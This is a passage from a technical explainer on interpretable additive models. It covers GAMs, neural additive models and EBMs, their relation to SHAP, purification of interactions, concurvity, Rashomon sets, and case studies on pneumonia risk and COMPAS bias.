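Each h is a quantity that a person can understand, such as a raw feature or the presence of a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. Each θ is a weight that a neural network computes from the whole input. The explanation of a prediction is the list of these quantities with their weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also require that k is small and that similar inputs get similar weights.

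A GAM is the special case in which every weight is fixed at 1 and each h depends on one feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related family, self-attributing networks, in which each term depends on a subset of the features. In a NAM each subset contains a single feature, while other members of the family use larger subsets.

Once the weights depend on the whole input, there is no longer one curve that holds for every case. Exclusive-or shows how much this matters. Its formula is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, and we can write it as a weighted sum of x1 and x2 in more than one way:

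| Version | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Contributions when both features are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − x2 | 1 − x1 | 0 and 0 |
| B | 1 − 2·x2 | 1 | −1 and +1 |

Both versions give the correct output for all four combinations, and in both the contributions add up exactly. But in version A neither feature contributed, while in version B their contributions cancelled out. Exact addition is therefore a weak guarantee if the weights are free to vary. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that without further constraints, their model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network.

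A self-explaining network can be trained with a penalty on the gap between each weight and the slope of the output with respect to that weight's quantity. A weight then shows how the prediction would change if its quantity changed slightly. The penalty can have little effect on accuracy, which on handwritten digits was 99.1% without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting. The explanation is still local, because the network needs a new set of weights for each patient, whereas a doctor can read a GAM's age curve once and apply it to every patient.

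### Why SHAP values match the curves

For an additive model, the post-hoc method and the built-in explanation turn out to agree. Let S be a set of features, and let v(S) be the average score when the features in S keep this case's values and the others take values drawn at random from the data, whatever the values in S are. If mj is the average of shape function fj over the data, then

v(S) = b + (sum of fi(xi) for features in S) + (sum of mj for features not in S)

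Revealing feature i replaces mi with fi(xi) and leaves everything else as it was:

v(S and i) − v(S) = fi(xi) − mi

No other feature appears on the right-hand side, so the change is the same in every order. The SHAP value is the average of these changes, so it equals fi(xi) − mi, the centred shape function. In the invented hospital model, the 78-year-old patient with three earlier admissions has SHAP values of +0.8 for age and +0.4 for admissions, the same as on the curves.

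Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved this as part of a more general result. They also trained a GAM with the InterpretML package and ran Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation, on its score. The SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

This holds even when the features are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But it requires the absent features to be drawn independently of the present ones. Observational SHAP instead draws them from cases that share the present features' values. Suppose a model uses only x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. Knowing x2 reveals x1, so observational SHAP gives x2 half the credit even though its curve is flat.

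The match also fails for probabilities, because the effect of three admissions on a probability depends on whether we add them before or after age. For simplicity, we start from the intercept's risk of 0.12. Averaging over the two orders gives the admissions a Shapley value of 6.4 percentage points for the 78-year-old patient and 4.0 for the 40-year-old, so no single curve of admissions could show both values.

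Interactions break the match in a more orderly way. Bordt and von Luxburg show that SHAP divides each interaction equally among its features:

SHAP value of i = fi + 1/2 of every pair term with i + 1/3 of every three-feature term with i + ...

The hospital model's heat map adds +0.5 for the 40-year-old patient with three admissions. Suppose the heat map averages zero along each row, each column and over all patients. The SHAP value for admissions is then 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, and that for age is −0.6 + 0.25 = −0.35. These values add up correctly, but they don't show how much came from the curves and how much from the heat map. A feature can even have a SHAP value of zero because several large interactions cancel out.

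To keep the parts separate, Bordt and von Luxburg introduce n-Shapley values, which also assign values to groups of up to n features. With n = 2, these values recover the curves and heat maps of a GA2M, again provided absent features are drawn independently. Larger groups are harder to estimate. In a test with an artificial checkerboard pattern, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-feature interaction precisely but only detect a seven-feature one.

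SHAP also measures the height of a curve, whereas LIME's local linear fit measures its slope. If the age curve is flat around 78 but stands at +0.8, SHAP gives an effect of 0.8 for a 78-year-old patient, while LIME gives almost none. Both are right, because age has raised the patient's score a great deal but being a year older would hardly change it.

### Which features settle a prediction?

Curves show what each feature contributes, but a loan applicant may want to know which facts were enough to decide the outcome. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same decision however the others vary, usually within a small range around their current values. The smallest such set is the most informative, but for a general neural network, finding it can take a number of proofs that grows exponentially with the number of features.

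Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that the problem is much easier for NAMs. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.95 and any score of at least zero means approval. Four features could lower the score by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 within the allowed range. Together, the first three can lower it by only 0.8, so fixing the fourth is enough to guarantee approval. A standard greedy method frees features one by one in an arbitrary order. If it frees the fourth feature first, it can't free any of the others, and its explanation has three features instead of one.

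The difficult part is finding each feature's largest possible drop. In an EBM, the program only has to compare the table entries within the range, but a neural network's curve could dip between any two points where it has been evaluated. Bassan and colleagues therefore use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output. They tighten the limits on each curve's lowest value until they can rank the features by their largest drops, then search the ranking for the shortest sufficient list.

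The table gives the average number of features in an explanation, with the computing time in seconds.

| Dataset | NAM method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive features first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| FICO credit scores | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The new method found sets at least as small on every dataset, though on the FICO data it was slower than both greedy methods.

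Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing the proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve. This took five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting sets on the credit data and 25% on the FICO data. Some of the others may still be sufficient, since verifiers have time limits and numerical tolerances. Even so, the result qualifies the claim that a NAM's graphs are exact, because a graph shows the exact function only at sampled points, and a decision close to the threshold can depend on the values between them.

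Adding interaction terms makes the problem hard again. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) that once a NAM has interaction terms of some fixed size, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as for a general network. The theorem does not specify that size, so it does not settle whether pairs alone are enough.

One feature can appear in several terms, so adding up the worst value of each term can give a total that never occurs. Suppose x2 is free to be 0 or 1 and appears in two terms. At 0 they contribute −2 and +3, and at 1 they contribute +3 and −2. The total is always +1, so the decision is safe, but the worst values add up to −4. Refaeli and colleagues offer a method that accepts this underestimate and treats each term separately. This makes the search manageable and still guarantees the decision, but may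 keep more features than necessary. If the interactions are sparse and overlap little, the researchers can find the true minimum.

### Additive models that imitate other models

Researchers sometimes train a GAM on another model's outputs instead of on real outcomes, which is called distillation. The curves then describe the GAM exactly but the original model only approximately. If the original model keeps making the decisions, the GAM is a surrogate, and Rudin's objection applies to it just as it does to LIME.

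In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to adjust the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm and reduce the charges for deviating from its schedule. They then trained EBMs to imitate the network's actions. The best EBM explained 61% of the variance in those actions, so its curves would be a poor guide to what the network does.

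Bruninx and colleagues, however, propose using the EBM itself as the controller, so its curves fully account for every action. In simulations based on six months of real data, the network cut the charges by 93%, and the EBM they recommend cut them by 82%. The network is used only to train the EBM, so differences between their outputs affect the cost but not the accuracy of the explanation.

The curves can also lead experts to change the model. The first EBM raised or lowered the farm's output according to its accumulated deviation from the schedule, even when that deviation came from a bad wind forecast. Bruninx and colleagues could not justify this to the grid operator, so they replaced the term with one that also accounts for the forecast error.

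### Limits of an exact account

An exact curve is only as clear as the feature on its horizontal axis. Agarwal and colleagues note that GAMs are interpretable only if their features are, and You and colleagues make the same point about self-attributing networks in general. A doctor can make sense of a curve for age, but learns very little from an equally exact curve for the brightness of one pixel or for a score from a separate, opaque model.

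The number of curves matters too. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. A reader of a model with hundreds of curves can still check one prediction by looking at its biggest contributions, but can't foresee how the curves will combine for the next case. Much smaller models can also be hard to interpret, as Bruninx and colleagues found with their full EBM, which has five curves and ten heat maps. The version they recommend has one curve and six heat maps, but its saving is smaller than the full EBM's 89%.

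Finally, an additive model's curves describe the model exactly, but they do not necessarily describe the world. For example, a curve can reflect doctors' decisions instead of patients' biology. Zhang and colleagues complain that papers often present shape functions as if they showed how things really are, and they urge restraint in calling these models interpretable. Quite different sets of curves can also predict the same data almost equally well.

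## Is the curve for a feature the only possible one?

Often it is not, and a reader who sees only one set of curves may draw conclusions that another, equally accurate set would contradict.

Centring removes the simplest ambiguity, the height of each curve. For example, *DNAMite* (2024), an additive model for the time until an event such as death, makes each curve's contributions sum to zero over the training data. Even after centring, whole shapes can move from one term to another.

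### Effects hidden in pair terms

In a GA2M, the function of a pair can absorb anything that the two single-feature curves could express. Take again two drugs that do harm only in combination. Let x1 and x2 be 1 for a patient who takes the drug and 0 otherwise, and let the harm score be x1·x2. One correct model has two flat curves and a heat map that is 1 where the patient takes both drugs and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose that patients take each drug independently with probability p. Then

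x1·x2 = p² + p(x1 − p) + p(x2 − p) + (x1 − p)(x2 − p)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives x1·x2 for any p, so this model is equally correct. It has an intercept of p², two curves that are no longer flat, and a different heat map. The new heat map averages zero for every value of x1 and every value of x2, so it contains nothing that a single-feature curve could express.

The curves in this second model depend on how common the drugs are:

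| Patients taking each drug | Curve without the drug | Curve with the drug | Variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | 0.09 | 82% |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 90% | −0.81 | 0.09 | 5% |

The rule for harm is the same in every row, but the first drug's average effect depends on how many patients take the second. The first drug is nearly harmless on average if few patients take the second, but adding it nearly always completes the dangerous combination if almost everyone does. The curve shows an average effect in one population, so a hospital with different patients would need different curves for the same model, even though the prediction for any given patient would stay the same.

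Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that the problem also affects the ordinary product terms of statistics. For example,

x1 + x2 + x1·x2 = (1 + x1)(1 + x2) − 1

The left side has two single-feature effects and an interaction, while the right side seems to be all interaction. If the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction on the left accounts for a third of the variance. Someone reading the right side would attribute all the variance to the interaction.

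### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues propose choosing the version whose interactions contain only what no smaller set of features can express. Purification moves everything else into the single-feature curves, which produces the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. In a purified heat map, every row and every column averages zero when each cell is weighted by how common it is. Only one decomposition meets this condition, unless the feature distribution is degenerate, as when one feature is a copy of another.

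The terms of a tree-based model are tables of numbers, so a short algorithm can purify them:

1. Compute the weighted average of each row of the heat map. Subtract it from the row and add it to that feature's curve at the same value.
2. Do the same for the columns, using the other feature's curve.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Centre the curves by moving their averages into the intercept.

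In the drug example with p = 0.5, the heat map starts with the values 0 and 0 for patients without the first drug, and 0 and 1 for patients with it. The row averages are 0 and 0.5. Moving them to the first drug's curve leaves −0.5 and +0.5 in the second row. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and moving these averages to the second drug's curve leaves a checkerboard with +0.25 where x1 and x2 are equal and −0.25 where they differ. Centring the first drug's curve gives it the values −0.25 and +0.25 too and makes the intercept 0.25, and the model's predictions are the same as before.

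One pass is enough when all cells have equal weight. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges quickly, and in their simulations the first pass moved almost everything that needed to move.

Purification can change what a model appears to show. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the raw heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Purification separated out the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, and this pattern disappeared.

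Lengerich and colleagues also reinterpreted a study that had discouraging results on whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants. The study used five artificial rules with names such as "interaction only" and "synergistic". After purification, four of the five rules contain interactions of the same strength but differ in their single-feature effects, which are three times as strong in the synergistic rule as in the interaction-only rule. The forests had found interactions more easily between features with strong effects of their own.

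A GA2M needs less purification than most models because its training fits the single-feature curves first. *DNAMite* also trains in two stages, to avoid purification. Experiments by Lengerich and colleagues suggest that training in stages does not quite remove the need for it. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the curve for age but noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many pairs. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification did not change the predictions, so the noise must already have been in the heat maps, where it was harder to see.

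Purification can be done with different weights. Equal weights count impossible combinations of features as much as common ones, while weights counted from the training data are unreliable in cells with few cases. Lengerich and colleagues tried both, along with a mixture of the two. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the choice changed how strong the single-feature effects looked, and in the intensive-care model it changed the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen near a value of 50. They consider the true distribution of the features the right choice, but it is seldom known. A purified curve is unique only for a given distribution, so a report that shows the curve should also name the distribution.

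### Features that can replace each other

Concurvity is dependence between features that lets a combination of shape functions imitate the shape function of another feature. In the extreme case, a table contains the same feature twice, for example a patient's age under two names. The data determine only the sum of the two curves. If the correct total is h, the model could use h and 0, h/2 and h/2, or 5h and −4h. In the last version, one copy of age appears extremely dangerous and the other strongly protective. Centring cannot rule out any of these splits, because all the curves can be centred, and purification does not help because the model has no pair terms.

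The training method then determines how the copies split the credit. Slow cyclic boosting gives each copy almost exactly half, which is why Krúpová and colleagues say it limits the effects of collinearity. It does avoid huge curves that cancel out, but the even split comes from the algorithm and is not evidence about the features. Sparse methods, which try to use few features, keep one copy and drop the other. Greedy boosting tends to do the same with near-copies, because the feature that is slightly better at the start usually stays slightly better. The output penalty of a NAM favours an even split, because the squares of two curves of h/2 add up to less than the square of one curve of h.

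An EBM's error bars do not reveal this ambiguity, because every bag splits the credit in much the same way.

Features that are similar but not identical cause a milder version of the problem. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, calculate how severe it can get. They study models with two additive parts, such as the effect of a brain scan and the effect of age. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of the first input can have with any function of the second. If the true relationship is additive, then

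mean squared error of either effect ≤ avoidable prediction error / (1 − ρ²)

A model can predict very well and still have badly wrong curves when ρ is close to 1. The avoidable prediction error is the mean squared error left after subtracting random noise. The error in an effect can be at most 1.3 times this error when ρ is 0.5, 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9 and 50 times when ρ is 0.99. There is no limit when ρ is 1.

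Flexible models can have concurvity even when their features are independent. A large neural network can take almost any values on a few hundred training points, so one feature's network can match the output of another's on those points. Pfeuffer and colleagues call this empirical concurvity. More data can remove it, but can't separate the effects of two features that are copies of each other in the whole population.

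### Penalising correlated curves

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, add a penalty to the training of NAMs and other differentiable GAMs. Training minimises

prediction error + λ · average of |corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))| over all pairs of features

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It applies to the curves' outputs and not to the raw features, because even uncorrelated features can lead to correlated curves. In one test, x1 was a normally distributed number, x2 was its absolute value, and the target was x2. The two features had no linear correlation, but the outputs of an ordinary NAM's two curves had a correlation of 0.92. With the penalty it was −0.03.

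In another test the target was x1, and x2 was irrelevant. When the features were independent, the penalty made no difference. When their correlation was 0.9, it made the NAM more likely to rely on x1, the correct feature. When they were identical, the NAM used one or the other, depending on its random starting weights.

Siems and colleagues then trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on Californian house prices. The penalty reduced the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out; with it, both were small. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

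The mean test RMSE rose from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues describe the general loss of accuracy as insignificant, but this 10% increase in error is substantial. In the original GA2M experiments, adding pair terms reduced the RMSE on Californian house prices by about 13%, so the penalty loses most of the accuracy that a much more complicated model would gain.

The penalty also did not remove all the differences between training runs. The importance of most features varied less from run to run, but for correlated features such as latitude and longitude it fell into two clusters, because each run tended to rely more on one feature of the pair. Each model became easier to read, but a reader could still draw different conclusions from two runs about what drives house prices.

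A more basic problem is that the correct curves may be correlated. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, and the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The correct curves are two straight lines whose outputs also have a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty counts against the correct model. A model that ignores x2 and predicts 1.9·x1 would avoid the penalty and still predict fairly well, but its curve would make x1 look almost twice as influential as it is.

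Pfeuffer and colleagues prove more generally that removing correlation changes which effect the model estimates. If age changes the brain and those changes raise the risk of a disease, a scan effect uncorrelated with age has to leave out part of the risk visible in the scan. Their alternative keeps both effects by training the image network first, then refitting only its last layer together with age, using different patients. In simulations, the estimated image effect approached the true one as the sample grew. The method did not converge when the image encoded the other variable perfectly, which makes the two inputs carry the same information, as identical features do.

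Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still be dependent, because correlation measures only linear relationships. They trained NAMs on the target min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, using two features with a correlation of 0.9. As they strengthened the penalty, the curves became less correlated but remained non-linearly related, so it was still hard to isolate either feature's contribution. They suggest penalising non-linear dependence as well. This target is a hard case for any GAM, since the minimum of two features is an interaction.

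Selecting a smaller set of features does not settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues generated data with seven features, in which the target depended directly on X1, X5 and X6. X5 was the square of X3 plus a little noise, so a curve for X3 could replace the one for X5. They trained NAMs with different sets of features, five times each:

| Features | Test RMSE |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
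| X1, X5, X6 (the direct causes) | 0.528 |
| X1, X3, X6 | 0.539 |

Random noise alone accounts for an RMSE of 0.5. The two smaller models differ by 0.011 in RMSE, and each varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an analyst without the formula could easily choose the wrong set of features. One model would show X5 as important and leave out X3, and the other would do the opposite.

### Different methods, different curves

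The choice of training method can change the conclusions people draw from real data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, a paper that shares its first author with NODE-GAM, compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten yes-or-no datasets. The datasets had between 457 and 284,807 cases and between 6 and 57 features. The researchers trained each model on five random splits of the data. The average AUCs included:

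| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| EBM, cyclic boosting | 0.866 |
| EBM, greedy boosting | 0.862 |
| XGBoost with one split per tree | 0.866 |
| Splines | 0.865 |
| Fused lasso (FLAM), which penalises changes in each curve's height | 0.864 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 |
| XGBoost with deeper trees (unrestricted) | 0.866 |

The leading GAMs are about equally accurate, but their curves can differ substantially, even for sensitive features such as race. On the COMPAS data, the greedy EBM had almost no race effect, while splines showed a strong one. Their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743, and both varied by more than 0.01 between splits. The fused lasso model had a flat curve for length of stay, while the spline curve rose steeply. An auditor who saw only the greedy EBM might conclude that race plays no part in the predictions, although the model may have captured the same pattern through features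 correlated with race.

Chang and colleagues therefore recommend detecting bias with methods that spread credit over many features. They also found that the greedy EBM was less accurate than the cyclic EBM for some minorities. On the COMPAS data, its error (cross-entropy) was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy EBM did better for the 11 Native American defendants. The evidence is somewhat stronger on a dataset of American incomes, where the greedy EBM's error was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

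Chang and colleagues tested which methods come closest to the true curves by keeping the real features and generating new outcomes from GAMs with known curves. Each method did best when a model of its own kind had generated the outcomes. Splines recovered smooth curves well but blurred sudden jumps. Boosted trees recovered jumps well but were worse on smooth curves, where they sometimes added false jumps. For blood pressure in the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, their curve jumped near 175 and 225 even though the true curve was smooth.

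On the real MIMIC-II outcomes in the same paper, the EBM's curve for blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute them to doctors treating patients more aggressively above round-number thresholds. That is plausible, but the curve alone cannot establish it, because trees also produced jumps at two of these values where there was no real jump.

Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based GAMs are the most trustworthy overall, but their test with known curves supports EBMs only modestly. They scored each method from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) on each kind of true curve and took its lowest score. These lowest scores averaged 54 for the fused lasso, 52 for XGBoost, 38 for the EBM and 35 for splines.

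More recently, Di Cecco (2026) found much closer agreement in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, after fitting GAMs to Californian house prices in four ways, including a NAM, backfitting with neural networks, and boosted trees. The curves for median income matched over the whole range. Those for house age, latitude and longitude matched wherever there were many houses and differed mainly in the sparse tails. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged.

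That rule works only when the features are reasonably distinct. Di Cecco warns that average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data hardly determine their separate curves, and methods may agree only because they are all biased towards smooth functions. Siems and colleagues found more variation on the same house-price data, perhaps partly because they used counts such as total bedrooms and households, both of which grow with district size. Comparing several methods is still useful, but agreement is weaker evidence when features nearly duplicate each other.

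### The set of good models

Many different models can be equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is close to the lowest possible. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), users should receive this whole set to choose from, instead of a single model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that for GAMs, the choice might be between a few features with complicated curves and more features with simple ones.

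A GAM has infinitely many near-optimal versions, so no program can list them all. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe the set geometrically:

1. Fix the bins of each feature, so that a model is just a list of heights, one for each bin.
2. Find the heights with the lowest loss, which combines prediction error with penalties for complexity.
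3. Set a limit, such as 1% above this minimum. The models within the limit form a rounded region around the best one.
4. Fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the region, and treat every point in it as a good model.

Merging two neighbouring bins requires their heights to be equal, which corresponds to a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Calculating this slice takes less than a thousandth of a second, whereas fitting a new ellipsoid took between 300 and 1,100 seconds.

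A user can use the ellipsoid to find what all good models have in common. In data on diabetes, Zhong and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance each feature could have in a good model. Glucose was dominant at both limits, so it is important whichever good model the user picks. This is much stronger evidence than a high importance score in one GAM.

Users can also request a particular shape. The diabetes model's curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a curve that never rises, the program found one within the set in 0.04 seconds. When they asked it to remove the jump by raising the curve to the left of it, the requested curve was outside the set, and the closest good model still had a small jump.

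Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of choice the best compromise, since experts can add knowledge that the data lack. But the result depends on the 1% limit, the penalties and the initial bins, and Zhong and colleagues leave open how a person could make sense of the enormous number of ways to merge bins. A lender could also abuse the freedom to choose by searching the set for the model whose curve for a sensitive feature looks most innocent. The model's accuracy would not reveal this, but publishing the range of good curves along with the chosen one would.

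### Thin data and missing values

Curves are least reliable where there are few cases, because even a large change to the curve there has almost no effect on the total error. Zhong and colleagues examined a sudden dip in the MIMIC-II risk curve for the PF ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The bin with the dip contained only 0.012% of the cases, or about three patients if the dataset had the 24,508 cases that Chang and colleagues report. When Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 good models from their ellipsoid, the curve dropped at this point in 7,012 of them and jumped up in some of the others.

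Chang and colleagues had found a dip in almost the same place, at a PF ratio of 332, but explained it differently. Doctors often do not measure the PF ratio of healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had replaced the missing values with the average, 332, so a group of low-risk patients appeared at exactly that value. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a bin containing all these patients would not be nearly empty. Zhong and colleagues may have been looking at a narrow bin next to the average, or at data prepared in another way. Readers can distinguish a dip caused by three patients from one caused by hundreds only if the plot also shows the number of cases in each bin.

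The EBM and the fused lasso confined the effect of the filled-in values to a sharp drop at 332. The spline could not bend that quickly, so its curve was too low from 300 to 600, and it underestimated the risk for patients whose PF ratio really was in that range.

InterpretML's separate bin for missing values avoids this distortion, although a low risk in that bin would still reflect the doctors' decision not to order a test. The bin helps only if the values are still marked as missing when training starts. Once someone has replaced them with the average, these patients look the same in the data as those with a measured value of 332.

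## Do the curves help people find and correct a model's errors?

Curves have helped people notice errors they could easily have missed in an unrestricted model, and redrawing a curve takes seconds. But there is little evidence that redrawn curves lead to better decisions, and tests of how well people read the plots have had mixed results.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

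The project also tried a method that learns readable if-then rules. One rule it learned was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a real pattern in the data. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might send patients with asthma home, where their risk would be much higher.

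The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without these patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with real patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing just one weight.

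Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used boosted trees to train a GAM and a GA2M on another of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and has 46 features from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The table gives the AUCs for this task and for a second one, predicting which patients return to hospital within 30 days.

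| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The GA2M was the most accurate of these models on the pneumonia data, using ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. The neural networks of the 1990s are not in the table, but they scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so they were probably about as accurate as the GA2M.

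The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its plot for asthma shows this clearly. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an editor could either delete the term, so that asthma has no effect on the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

Neither repair recovers the true risk of sending a patient with asthma home. Most of the patients with asthma in the data had received intensive care, so the data provide little evidence about what happens without it. Deleting the term treats asthma as neutral, and an expert has to choose a positive value by judgement. The test data can't show which repair is better, because the patients in it received the same care. An edited model should be slightly less accurate than the original on those patients, even if it is much safer for deciding whom to admit.

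### Which odd curves are errors?

Caruana and colleagues found two more curves like the one for asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk of death, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana's team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. Deleting only the asthma term could leave part of the treatment effect in other curves, because many people with asthma may also have a record of lung disease or wheezing.

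The heart-rate curve had a different problem. It was high at very low and very high heart rates and flat from 40 to 120, a range that includes nearly every healthy adult. When Caruana and colleagues checked the data, they found no patients in that range. The records gave a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had considered it normal.

The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86 and drops above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump could be due to retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second to doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They think the drop is probably overfitting, since there are very few patients of that age. But the curve alone can't show which explanation is right. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model is based on correlations, and that such details could also come from interactions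 or from features missing from the data.

Some curves that look like errors are probably correct. Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM on the MIMIC-II data to predict deaths in intensive care, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with AIDS. Doctors told them this made sense, because AIDS is one of the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care, and a patient admitted for it is usually not there for something worse. The curve resembles the one for asthma, but this model compares only patients already in intensive care. Using the curve to decide whom to admit would be dangerous.

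The pneumonia case shows that a readable model can bring a dangerous pattern to people's attention, but the explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma, not from the model. The case is also a favourable example, because Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem when they trained the GA2M.

### A model with over 4,000 terms

The readmission model is much larger. Its training data covered 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, including test results, doctors' notes and earlier hospital stays. The GA2M had 4,456 terms, far too many to review one by one, so Caruana and colleagues took individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each added to the patient's risk.

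One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, compared with an average rate of 8.9%. The four largest contributions came from counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, ten in the last six months and four in the last three months. The next two came from large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. For another high-risk patient, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. These six terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7, not by three as Caruana and colleagues write.

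Lists like these are useful to a doctor, but they cover only a small part of the calculation. The score has to rise by about 5 for the probability to go from 8.9% to 93%. The first patient's six largest terms add up to 1.5, about 30% of that rise, and the rest is spread over many smaller terms. The four counts of hospital stays overlap, since a stay last month appears in all of them, so how the model divides credit among them is partly arbitrary.

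Sorting the terms for each patient can reveal errors, but only in terms that rank high for the patients someone checks. A harmful pattern that affects a rare group could go unnoticed among thousands of plots, even though each plot is readable.

### Training with race, then removing it

Agarwal and colleagues used a NAM to look for racial bias in the COMPAS data, a set of records that ProPublica had released on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The NAM predicted which defendants would reoffend, and its race curve was higher for Black defendants than for white or Asian defendants.

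They then trained a multitask NAM, with separate curves for women and men. The men's race curve looked much like the original one, as expected, since men make up 81% of the data. The women's race curve was lower than the men's for Black people and higher for white and Hispanic people. Charge severity mattered almost twice as much for women as for men. These differences are less certain than the main result, because the data included far fewer women. The AUC for women rose from 0.716 to 0.723 with the multitask model, but it varied by about 0.02 between test splits.

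To correct the bias, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training the model with race and then setting the race curve to zero. They argue that leaving race out from the start would make things worse, because correlated features would take over its effect. They expect the edited model to have a lower AUC but think it may be fairer for bail decisions. They report no results for it.

An invented example shows when this works. Two groups are the same size, and in the past outcomes everyone in group B scored 1 point higher than everyone in group A. Nothing else affects the outcome, but 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one district.

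| Model | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|
| Trained with race and district, not edited | 1.00 |
| Trained with district only | 0.36 |
| Trained with race and district, race curve set to zero | 0.00 |
| Trained with race and an exact copy of it, race curve set to zero | about 0.50 |

A model trained without race uses the district as a substitute, predicting 0.8 inside it and 0.2 elsewhere, which preserves 36% of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues are right that training with race works better in this case, because it lets the model attribute the whole gap to race, and setting the race curve to zero then removes the gap.

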